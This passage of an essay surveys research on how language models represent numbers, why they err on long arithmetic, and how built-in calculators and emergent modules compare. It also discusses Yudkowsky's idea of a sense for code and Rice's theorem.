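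Even the successful networks learned only some remainders. Their scores for division by 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, stayed near chance. Fu and colleagues also trained networks only on addition and varied the base of the numbers. Networks trained in base 10 had excellent representations of remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 had them for 3, 5 and 15. Networks trained in base 16 developed no usable representations of this kind. According to the researchers, this is because a problem about remainders after division by 10 splits into independent problems about 2 and 5. The number 15 splits similarly into 3 and 5, but 16 does not split because 2 is its only prime factor.

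The way text is split into tokens also affects how networks represent numbers. When every number in an addition problem fitted into one token, the networks developed different codes depending on their random starting weights and the training method. When the problems had up to nine digits, which the model received three at a time, the networks developed the same code. Each token of the answer then depends only on a remainder after division by 1,000, so the task itself favours a code based on remainders.

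A quantity is the same in any base, so these networks have learned something about numerals as well as numbers. All the models that learned from ordinary text read numbers in base 10, so the similarity between them is weaker evidence than it first seems for the idea that circles are the natural way for a mind to represent numbers.

### Where long sums go wrong

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested how well models add numbers of different lengths. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they made 100 random problems and told the models to write just the answer. The accuracy of all six models without a programming tool, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

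Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One was misalignment, or adding digits from the wrong columns. For instance, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number is shifted one place left, the answer becomes 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched the sum produced by such a shift. A random wrong answer would do so about 0.002% of the time.

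Some of this comes from the way models receive numbers. GPT-5 gets digits in groups of three, with any one or two left over at the end, and it was more accurate when none were left over. Claude Opus 4.1 seems to use similar groups, and when it misaligned two numbers, it was most often off by exactly three places. Children also put digits in the wrong column, but they have no particular reason to be off by three.

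The other common mistake was in what Bie and colleagues call close carries. The models sometimes carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. They rarely made such mistakes when the total was further from the threshold. Carries are awkward for a model that must write the answer straight away, because it writes from left to right and has to get the first digit right before it has written the later digits on which it depends. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000.

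Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of these errors. It assumes that a language model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. Its chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Of the 100 pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries (carries from other columns don't change the proportion). If *p* is 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99^19, or about 83%. For a ten-digit sum, which has about two close carries, it is 98%. A language model can therefore be very reliable at each step and still get many long problems wrong.

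They tested the idea on problems with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many of the carries each model got right before its first mistake. The formula fit the results well for some models, especially Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, so their errors were not completely independent.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why 9 and 10 are so hard to tell apart. The researchers looked inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while it added three ten-digit numbers at a time, and found that it represents a carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the quantity carried into the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues argue that the model estimates the continuous quantity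 with some random error and then rounds it down.

An error of 0.02 is enough to push an estimate of 1.98 up to 2 and give the wrong carry, while an estimate of 1.51 would have to be off by about 0.5. If, for illustration, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the model will read 1.98 as 2 or more about a third of the time and will almost never get 1.51 wrong. The errors did cluster near whole numbers, as this account predicts. The account also fits the results of Bie and colleagues. When a model adds two numbers, a column total of 9 puts the pressure to carry between 0.9 and 1, just below the threshold, and a total of 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1, just above.

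Wen and colleagues could often read the correct digit from the model's activity even when the model produced a wrong one, so the model didn't always use the information it had. They detected and corrected many errors by checking two of the model's internal signals against each other.

### Multiplication and parity

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, looked for the same kind of error in multiplication. They gave five small open models 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits, and allowed no written working. The carry theory, which worked for addition, fitted worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Carries in multiplication are larger and depend on one another, which may have hidden the simple pattern.

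Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, but 92.7% of the wrong digits matched the correct digit in being odd or even. Random guessing would achieve this only 44% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits match. For 47 × 86, which is 4,042, a typical mistake would be 4,022 or 4,062 rather than 4,032.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
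| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

These errors make sense if numbers lie on circles. If a network's period-2 circle is reliable but its period-5 circle is imprecise, it will often choose a wrong digit of the right parity. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, but so far they have examined only its answers, not its internal workings. The other two model families show no such effect, and the smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate despite a weaker effect, so a model that tracks parity well isn't necessarily better at multiplication.

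Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also about the right size, with an average error of 1.1%. In the highest columns of the longest answers, most wrong digits were off by one, as they were in addition.

### With room to work

Models do much better when they can write out their reasoning. A model can then begin with the units column, write down each carry and use it in the next step, much as people do on paper. In autumn 2026, with up to 32,768 tokens for each answer, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of the 220 problems in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. The models got every multiplication right, including those of two 20-digit numbers, and failed only on some sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

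Bie and colleagues doubted in February that making models bigger would be enough to solve the problem. The autumn results don't test that directly, since the newer models differ in more than size and had plenty of room to work through the sums. But poor addition is clearly not a fixed limit of language models. Bie and colleagues point out that networks of this design can in principle add exactly, so the difficulty is getting them to learn a reliable method.

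The remaining errors are what we would expect if each step carries a small chance of a mistake. To get a 1,000-digit sum right 90% of the time, a model that works column by column can make only about one mistake in 10,000 columns. People would also find that accuracy hard to reach, even with paper.

### Is this a number sense?

Like humans and other animals, language models represent the rough size of numbers, but too imprecisely to tell close numbers apart from that alone. They have also learned a separate way to be exact. In that respect they are more like an educated adult, who has both the approximate number system and memorised arithmetic facts, than like an infant.

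The circles have no obvious counterpart in the number sense of animals. In monkeys and crows, neighbouring numbers produce similar brain activity, but on a period-10 circle, 5 shares a position with 15 and 95 and sits opposite 10. The kinds of error also differ. Weber's law doesn't apply to the circles, where the last digit of 95 is as easy to read as that of 15. An animal comparing groups of dots would not do better at parity than at telling a difference of one from a difference of two.

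The closest human counterpart is our written notation. As Kantamneni and Tegmark point out, decimal digits are a kind of helix, because the units digit repeats every ten numbers and the tens digit every hundred. People add with digits instead of measuring lengths on a slide rule because small errors in size don't spoil the answer, and circles help a network for the same reason. So the models may have turned our notation into something closer to perception.

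For small numbers, the circular code works quickly and the rest of the network can use it, as we would expect of a native faculty. The models produce two-digit sums without writing any steps, and the Anthropic researchers found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that contain no sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume came out in 1960, dated from 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

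The feature contributed automatically whenever a sum was relevant, whereas someone using a calculator must first decide what to add. But the model often makes errors when the numbers are long and it can't write anything down, and this fluency doesn't extend to properties such as divisibility by 7, at least in the networks that Fu and colleagues trained. The code seems to be native in roughly the way that multiplication tables are native to a well-drilled adult.

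The models learned this method of addition from text full of numbers, so it isn't innate. But nobody designed it, which is good evidence that specialised faculties can form during training without being planned. It isn't yet evidence of an advantage over humans, because they can also do sums like 36 + 59.

### Theorems and slips

These mistakes came from a generation of models that was already good at advanced mathematics. Models from Google and OpenAI won medals at international mathematics competitions in 2025, when other models from the same companies could not reliably add two 20-digit numbers. Bolton and colleagues note that by October 2026, AI had settled some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

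Bie and colleagues write that arithmetic and higher mathematics are "strongly ordered" for people, with arithmetic as the foundation. Sotala's example of number relies on a similar assumption. If a mind can prove new theorems while making mistakes in addition, arithmetic seems less necessary as a foundation than he assumed.

Adding correctly and understanding numbers are different abilities. A model that gets one carry wrong in a 100-digit sum can still explain what a carry is, state that every whole number has a successor, and use that fact in a proof. It is more like a mathematician who is careless with sums than like Sotala's creature, which could only follow the rules without understanding them. Proofs in higher mathematics seldom require adding long numbers, so a model's addition errors need not affect its proofs much.

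The contrast is evidence against one version of the claim, that fast and accurate calculation is what makes mathematics accessible. It also suggests that people learn mathematics in the order they do partly because of how they are taught. Children spend years on sums before they see a proof, but a language model is trained on text that contains both and can become good at either first.

It is harder to test whether mathematics depends on a grasp of exact number, because no model that does well at mathematics clearly lacks one. Researchers could try to create such a model by disabling its representations of number, then check whether it could still follow a proof in geometry or logic. Kantamneni and Tegmark disabled the helix in GPT-J, but they measured the effect only on addition, and GPT-J was already too weak at proofs for a proof test to show much decline.

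## Does a built-in module beat a learned skill or an outside tool?

Engineers can make a language model's arithmetic more reliable by letting it call a calculator, by training it to calculate well, or by building a calculator into the network. Comparing these options shows whether a mind benefits from having a faculty inside it, and whether somebody has to design that faculty.

Calling an outside tool is the usual choice. To work out 3 + 5, the model writes a one-line program and pauses. Separate software runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues. The sum is as reliable as the software, but the model still has to detect when a calculation is needed and write the correct program.

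### A calculator between two layers

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, put a calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B. They left the model's own weights unchanged and inserted a new module near the start of the network, with 17 million weights of its own. They call it the Integrated Gated Calculator, and it works in four steps:

1. The module waits until the user's message ends, because an unfinished question may not yet say what to calculate.
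2. It picks out the numbers and the operation from the network's activity and converts them into digits.
3. Ordinary calculator code, running on the same chip as the network, computes the answer.
4. The module adds the answer to the network's activity for the tokens that follow. Adjustable gates control how much it adds, so it can leave the activity alone when the text needs no arithmetic.

The calculator makes training harder. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the network's final error. But a calculator that accepts only whole digits doesn't respond to tiny changes, so this method can't adjust the weights that come before it. Dietz and Klakow therefore trained the second step separately by giving the module the correct numbers and operation for each example.

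They tested the result on a standard set of problems with numbers of up to five digits. For comparison, they gave another copy of Llama an ordinary trainable add-on of the same size and trained it on the same examples. PaLM, a Google model with more than 500 billion weights, had the best earlier scores.

| Operation | Llama with ordinary add-on | Llama with calculator | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% | 94% |
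| Subtraction | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% | 91% |
| Division | 75% | 98% | 97% |

PaLM had only a few worked examples in its prompt, so the comparison with it is rough. Comparing the two Llamas is fairer, and there the calculator made by far the biggest difference in multiplication. The calculator is exact, so the remaining errors presumably arose when the module read the question or passed on the answer.

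Dietz and Klakow also tried a hybrid that added a path around the calculator, so the network could also learn arithmetic in the ordinary way. The hybrid did worse than the calculator alone. They suspect that the extra path learned faster than the calculator module, generalised badly and then interfered with the module.

The module has a fixed maximum number of digits, ten in this version, and does one calculation per problem. Dietz and Klakow tested it on simple, recognisable questions and left word problems for later. They froze the rest of the model, so it could not learn to use exact arithmetic in longer reasoning. They suggest including the module in a model's main training, so that the model could use it as a step in other tasks. They have not run that experiment, which would be much more relevant to digital minds.

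### Compiling a program into the weights

The calculator in Llama is still conventional code with a network around it. Researchers can also choose a network's weights so that running the network amounts to running a program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou et al., 2023) shows how to do this with a Transformer that repeatedly processes its own output. *ALTA* (2025) describes a compiler that translates programs into Transformer weights, including a program that adds numbers of any length.

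In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos (2026) describes a more practical version that he and others built at the company Percepta. The weights of their small Transformer contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction language that software can translate C programs into. The network takes in the program as tokens and writes out every step of running it as further tokens. To add 3 and 5, it puts each number on a stack, replaces them with 8, outputs 8 and halts.

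An ordinary computer overwrites its memory, but a Transformer can only read earlier tokens. To read the value stored at address *i*, it therefore has to find the right token among all those it has written. Suppose each stored address *j* carries the pair (2*j*, −*j*²), and the network gives it the score 2*ij* − *j*². The score is highest when *j* equals *i*. When *i* is 5, for example, addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24.

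Using pairs of numbers also makes the search fast. Each pair is a point on a plane, and geometry gives a way to find the highest-scoring point without checking them all. After a million tokens, ordinary attention would have to check a million points. The number of steps in the geometric search grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The network produced more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, and it solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a conventional solver. Later that month, Percepta's public page had transformer-vm, software for compiling programs directly into the weights so that they don't have to be entered as tokens.

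Tzamos compares models that use tools to people who build aeroplanes but still can't fly themselves. He argues that a system that can't compute "cannot truly internalize what computation is." This seems too strong, since mathematicians understand long division well and still make mistakes when doing it. A network that runs a Sudoku solver perfectly might also have no idea what a Sudoku is. The example network in the post has only seven layers and 36 numbers for each token, and Tzamos leaves combining such an executor with a larger, more general model to future work.

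### Sketchpad

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, from October 2026, instead has a network learn the individual steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic while ordinary software manages the paper. The network is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that can read images, plus an adapter, a set of extra trained weights about 1.2% of the model's size.

The paper is a grid of cells, each blank or containing a digit. At every step the software shows the network a picture of three cells and a symbol for the current operation. When multiplying 47 by 86, for instance, the network first gets 7, 6 and a blank where a carry would go. It outputs the digit 2, the carry 4 and a code for the next operation. The software writes these down and then shows it 4, 6 and the carried 4. The right output is now the digit 8 and the carry 2. The network gets no other information, not even a record of its earlier steps.

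This restriction limits the network to a small number of possible views. For addition, the carry is either 1 or blank, and each of the other two cells holds one of ten digits or is blank, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. Multiplication, subtraction and division bring the total to 2,446. Mohsenvand checked them all on a laptop in three and a half minutes. The network got every one right, while the same model without the adapter got 12 right.

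A sum of 1,000 digits takes more steps than a sum of ten digits, but the network's input at each step is still one of the same 242 views. A network that is right on every view is therefore right on sums of any length, if the surrounding software works correctly. Mohsenvand proved this in the proof-checking language Lean.

Differences in rounding between chips, or processing several views at once, can slightly change the scores the network gives to possible outputs. On every view, the correct output led its nearest rival by at least 3.02 points, so at least one of the two scores would have to change by 1.51 points or more to reverse their order. In Mohsenvand's tests, processing views in batches changed no score by more than 1.09 points.

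Testing can't give the same guarantee for a model that rereads its earlier steps, as language models do when they write out their reasoning. Mohsenvand proved this by constructing a model whose slight bias towards a wrong answer grows as the text gets longer. For any finite set of tests, some version of this model passes them all but fails on a longer problem. Passing tests therefore can't rule out such a flaw in a real language model, though the proof doesn't show that any real model has one.

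The 220 problems on which the leading models did so well in autumn 2026 come from his comparison of Sketchpad with ten language models. They were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The results for some of the systems were:

| System | All 220 problems | The 20 sums of 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 220 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | 17 |
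| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 199 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B without the adapter | 23 | 0 |

Each model had one attempt at each problem, so gaps of a few problems could be due to chance. Nine of Gemini's 13 failures happened because it ran out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude gave wrong answers that were complete and in the same form as their correct ones, so a user would have had no warning that they were wrong.

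The comparison favors Sketchpad in one respect, because its software keeps the digits in the right columns. Misaligned columns were one of the two common causes of error when earlier models added without written working. An ordinary calculator program would also have solved all 220 problems, and much faster, since Sketchpad takes about a tenth of a second per step and typically seven seconds for a division. Sketchpad is new in that a trained network carries out each step and its accuracy is guaranteed.

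Mohsenvand also built algebra on top of the arithmetic. Conventional code chooses the steps for solving an equation or factoring a polynomial, and the network computes every number. The guarantee covers those numbers but not the choice of steps, so the code checks its answers before returning them.

The new skill damaged some of the model's other abilities. An early version of the adapter lowered the model's accuracy at following instructions by 16.4 percentage points. Mohsenvand therefore added a switch that multiplies the adapter's contribution by 1 or 0, and at 0 the model behaves exactly like the original.

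Something still has to determine when to turn the switch on. When Mohsenvand left this to the original model, it used the sheet in only about 81% of the cases that called for it. He then trained a conversational version that keeps the adapter on and determines when to use the sheet. This version used the sheet in 99% of the cases that called for it and set up the right calculation for 93% of word problems written for the test.

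However, this version did worse than the original model on school maths problems, the kind for which people most often need arithmetic. It scored 49.1% on 1,069 problems that he had not used during development, compared with 54.9% for the original. It did worse even on problems where it didn't use the sheet, so the extra training seems to have weakened its reasoning over several steps.

### Part of the mind, or a closer tool?

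If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his memory, then whether a calculator is part of a mind depends more on how easily the rest of the mind can use it than on whether they share a chip.

By that standard, the conversational version of Sketchpad is a tool user. It writes a short program, pauses, and receives the result as text, as it would with an outside calculator. It is an unusual tool user because the same network that writes the program also computes the digits. Similarly, a person doing a sum on paper recalls the single-digit facts from memory and uses the paper to keep track of the rest.

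The calculator in Llama is closer to a faculty. It reads the question from the network's activity and puts the answer back there, so the model doesn't have to write anything. But it runs at a fixed moment, and the model never learned to use it in its reasoning. Percepta's network does all its computing in its own weights, but it isn't part of a larger mind that could use the results.

The addition that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned during ordinary training is less reliable than any of these, but it is better connected to the rest of the model, which also uses it when processing text that doesn't pose an addition problem. No one has shown a model using a built-in calculator in this way.

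Dietz and Klakow's proposal to include the calculator from the start of training could change that. They point out that a model without a calculator has to learn to guess the results of sums, and must unlearn those guesses if someone adds a calculator later. A model that always had exact arithmetic might come to rely on it throughout its reasoning. A good test would be to give the model an argument about another subject that contains a multiplication error, and see whether it notices the error without being asked to check.

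Even then, the advantage over humans could be modest. Children who learn mental abacus calculation come to use an outside tool in their heads, though it takes them years. A digital mind could acquire its calculator much faster and copy it to others. That is a large quantitative advantage, but it would be doing the same arithmetic.

### Modules that nobody designed

Ordinary training can also produce specialised parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights. It used 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects, and nine tested reasoning about people.

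For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each artificial neuron mattered by multiplying the change in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that activity. They compared the top 0.1% of neurons across tasks. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%.

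To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers ablated those used for one task by replacing their activity with the activity from the other problem in the pair. Across the other 45 tasks, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy within the domain | Fall in other domains |
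|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Models with disabled language neurons mostly reasoned as before but made grammatical mistakes. When the physical-reasoning neurons were disabled instead, the models wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This resembles the double dissociations that neuropsychologists look for, except that the researchers could choose exactly which neurons to disable and repeat the experiment in six models.

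Tasks within a domain also tend to use similar words, so the groups of neurons might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a much weaker model that can represent the meanings of social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but lacked the finer divisions between kinds of reasoning. This comparison isn't conclusive on its own, because GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways, but further controls for similarity of meaning gave the same result.

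Arithmetic, logic and code shared many neurons in these models. Humans also use one brain network for all three, the "multiple demand" network, which supports many kinds of difficult thinking. The specialised part that training produces may therefore serve formal reasoning in general, including work with numbers. This would make it hard to interpret a test in which researchers disable a model's grasp of number and then ask it for a proof in logic. If the proof failed, they might have damaged neurons that the model also uses for logic.

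Another study, *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026), found much less modularity in Command A+, a mixture-of-experts model from Cohere. In this kind of model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Command A+ has 128 such experts and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. The researchers identified the 16 experts most associated with each of six subjects: mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Before disabling any experts, they decided to count a group as a module only if disabling it harmed its own subject at least three times as much as any other.

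Only the Arabic experts clearly passed. Without them, the model's next-token predictions were about six times as uncertain in Arabic text, and much less affected in other languages. Disabling the mathematics experts lowered accuracy in mathematics by 16 points and in general reasoning by 11, though these figures come from tests of 25 and 80 questions. Some groups passed or failed depending on which texts or measures the researchers used.

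The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Salomone and colleagues compared languages with one another, and mathematics with code and general reasoning. Han and colleagues would group most of these subjects under either language or formal reasoning, and also found a lot of sharing within each domain. Command A+ could therefore have a clear division between language and formal reasoning that Salomone's test would have missed. The studies also disabled very different parts of their models, 0.1% of the neurons in one and an eighth of the selectable experts in the other.

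Designers can also encourage specialisation without writing the specialised skills themselves. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of a trained language model into four modules based on human brain networks, including those for language, logic and social reasoning. They then trained the model further in stages that gave each module its own speciality. The resulting model matched or beat comparable models on reasoning tests, and disabling a module substantially reduced its performance.

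AlKhamissi and colleagues also used a method from neuroscience to find which parts of their model responded to each kind of task. The method identified the language and logic modules as intended, but not the social one, perhaps because the social test had too few examples. Their work shows that building a model from separate modules need not make it worse, and doing so makes the model's behaviour easier to inspect and control. But the work gives little reason to think that the modules let a model do anything a similar model without them can't.

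### Should designers build structure in?

Psychologists and AI researchers have long disagreed about how much specialised structure a mind needs from the start. Sotala's argument from boundless possibilities comes from a 1992 work by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) explains that Cosmides and Tooby later added that evolution can change one specialised module without disturbing the others, which should favour minds made of such modules.

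The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar case about AI in a 2018 paper, arguing that artificial systems need more innate machinery, including ways to represent objects, sets, places and causes. He pointed out that even AlphaZero, famous for teaching itself chess and Go, started with a built-in method for searching through possible moves. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) goes further and argues that language models use a single mechanism for every kind of cognition, so agents that act in a messy world need separately designed modules. One would manage structured knowledge, for example, and engineers could retrain it without changing the others.

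The computer scientist Richard Sutton took the opposite view in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but as computers became faster, programs that used general methods of search and learning overtook theirs. Sutton concluded that we should build in only methods that let a system make discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

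Sutton and Marcus agree that something has to be built in, because a system can't learn without a method of learning, but they disagree about how specific it should be. The results of Han and colleagues support Sutton's view, because one general design and one training method produced parts specialised for different kinds of thought. The results are also evidence against the claim that a language model has only one mechanism, unless "mechanism" means the training method or the network's general design.

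The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. In early 2025, the copy of Llama without a calculator got only 22% of multiplications right, despite special training. By October 2026, the leading general models could multiply two 20-digit numbers without a mistake by writing out their reasoning, so they didn't need a calculator module for this. But they had learned a method that people had already discovered and written down. They also still got some very long sums wrong, where a designed system could guarantee the right answer.

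Sketchpad combines the two approaches. Its network learned every digit fact by training, but a designer decided what input it received at each step, and the guarantee depends on that decision. Design seems to have an advantage when people know an exact method and need it to work on untested cases. But it is a poor route to a qualitative advantage, because it relies on methods that people already understand, such as long division. A module that gave a digital mind ideas beyond ours would have to come from training, or from a mind that had already discovered those ideas some other way.

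The specialised parts of a mind may all start out alike. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cerebral cortex consists of many similar columns of cells, and that each column's job depends on its inputs. Neuroscientists still argue about how similar the columns are and whether they have any function of their own. Kvalsund and Lepperød review artificial networks built on the same plan. Copies of a single module take on different roles in these networks, and can exchange roles when researchers rearrange their inputs, so a module doesn't always have to be designed for the role it performs.

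So present language models can develop specialised faculties through training, without having them built in, at least when the faculties are like those that humans have. Training is less certain to produce faculties that humans lack. The models learned from text written by people whose brains already separate language from physical and social reasoning, and the text may carry traces of that separation.

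Han and colleagues propose a more general cause. When the same neurons serve two unrelated tasks, learning one can overwrite the other, and using both at once can mix them up. Separate neurons avoid this interference. For example, Sketchpad's early adapter damaged instruction-following, and Mohsenvand solved the problem with a switch that kept the new skill separate. Saving energy, another common explanation for specialised brain areas, can't explain specialisation in these models, because their training doesn't penalise using more neurons.

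A digital mind trained on problems very different from ours should develop different modules if interference is the main cause, but mostly the same modules as ours if the main cause is human text. One result that Han and colleagues cite supports interference. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues found that image networks trained to recognise both faces and objects had developed a separate part for each. Those networks learned from pictures, not text, although people had chosen the categories.

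## Could an artificial mind perceive what humans must reason out, such as code?

Yudkowsky's main example of a new faculty is a sense for code, which he called a "codic cortex". *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes how a person understands a program that plays noughts and crosses. They work out what each line does and infer from this that the program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, they soon lose track of the code and reason instead from what they know about it. A mind with a sense for code would take in the whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and notice its features as we notice that a knife has a sharp edge.

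Many programs use pointers, which hold the address of some data in memory, and a program can crash if it follows an empty one. A mind with a built-in sense for code would notice a missing check for an empty pointer without looking for it. Yudkowsky suggested that this sense could run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a rough impression of what the line does.

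He did not count compilers, Deep Blue or spreadsheets as having or being such a sense. Deep Blue evaluated chess positions one at a time and, as far as he knew, did not detect patterns that recurred among them. He required a sense to help a larger mind form concepts about what it represents, and a spreadsheet doesn't do this for budgets, though it represents them well.

### The blind painter

Yudkowsky took his main design principle from colour vision. The light reaching the eye from an object depends on the object's surface and the light falling on it. Natural light varies in about three ways: in brightness, between the yellow of direct sun and the blue of shade, and between red and green with the height of the sun and the moisture in the air. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued that we have three kinds of colour receptor because three are just enough to compensate for these changes.

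Natural surfaces vary in five to seven ways, so human vision, with three kinds of receptor, misses some real differences between them. But a given surface looks roughly the same colour from noon to sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense should detect what stays the same when other things change. We see a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn, and a sense for code should similarly recognise the same algorithm in two different listings.

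He compared human programmers to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex. We write programs the way such a painter would paint, one dot at a time. He thought this explains why programs break so easily and why an AI with a sense for code might overtake us.

The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* objects that programming is about the hardest thing people do and draws on everything else they know. A special organ could speed up the bookkeeping, but the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject. People have also become much better programmers without a new sense. With modern languages, a few lines do what took a box of punched cards in the 1970s.

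This is a good argument against expecting the sense alone to make a great programmer, but it could still help, as eyesight helps an architect. A better reason for doubt is that practice already gives programmers some of what Yudkowsky wanted. Experienced programmers recognise common patterns in code at a glance, much as readers recognise words.

### Two ways to compute a Fibonacci number

Yudkowsky's test case for the sense was the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program follows this definition directly. To find the fifth number, it calls itself to find the fourth and the third, and each of those calls leads to more. An iterative program starts with 0 and 1 and uses a loop to add the last two numbers.

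The plain recursive program repeats a lot of work. To find the fifth number it makes 15 calls, and it works out the second number three separate times. If F(n) is the nth Fibonacci number, the number of calls is

calls(n) = 2F(n + 1) − 1

For n = 30, F(31) is 1,346,269, so the program makes 2,692,537 calls, while the loop does about 30 additions. For n = 60, the program makes about five trillion calls, which would take nearly 14 hours at 100 million calls per second. The loop would need about 60 additions.

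A useful sense for code would have to show both that the two programs give the same result and that one takes far longer to run. A mind that perceived only the result might choose the program that takes 14 hours, while one that perceived only the steps would see little in common between the programs. Human vision similarly lets us see both that a pawn is the same one as before and that it has tilted.

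The text of a program is a poor guide to either property. With a line or two added to store and reuse each result, the recursive program looks almost the same but makes only 59 calls for n = 30. Whether two programs give the same result can also depend on which inputs we allow. Given −1, a recursive program that stops only at 0 and 1 will keep calling itself with ever smaller numbers, whereas a typical loop finishes at once.

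A forum post, *Sensory modality for code*, tries to design the sense by analogy with a camera above a robot football match. The vision system reduces the picture to the positions of the ball and the robots, discarding details such as the robots' texture. For code, the system might group lines into boxes labelled with what they do, then group those boxes into larger ones. The post doesn't work out how to write the labels. Shortening a piece of code is easy, but describing what it does separately from how someone wrote it is much harder. Ideally, the mind could rewrite the program from the description alone. The Fibonacci example adds another difficulty, because the label "finds the nth Fibonacci number" would leave out how much computation the code needs.

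### Why no sense could cover every program

No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property.

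No method can always recognise whether two programs are equivalent, and the proof is short. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P and then outputs 0, and a program R that just outputs 0. Q and R behave alike if P finishes, but differ if P runs forever. A method that could always recognise equivalent programs could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing's 1936 work implies is impossible.

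The theorem applies to both digital minds and humans, so it rules out a perfect sense for code but not one that is much better than ours. Yudkowsky points out that vision is limited too. Only the rods and cones, the first layer of the retina, work on every possible pattern of light. Later stages rely on regularities in ordinary scenes and would be useless on random dots. He thought that if a sense for code worked equally well on all programs, it was probably extracting the wrong information. A good one would work on the kinds of programs people write, and might produce illusions on others.

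### How well do language models recognise equivalent programs?

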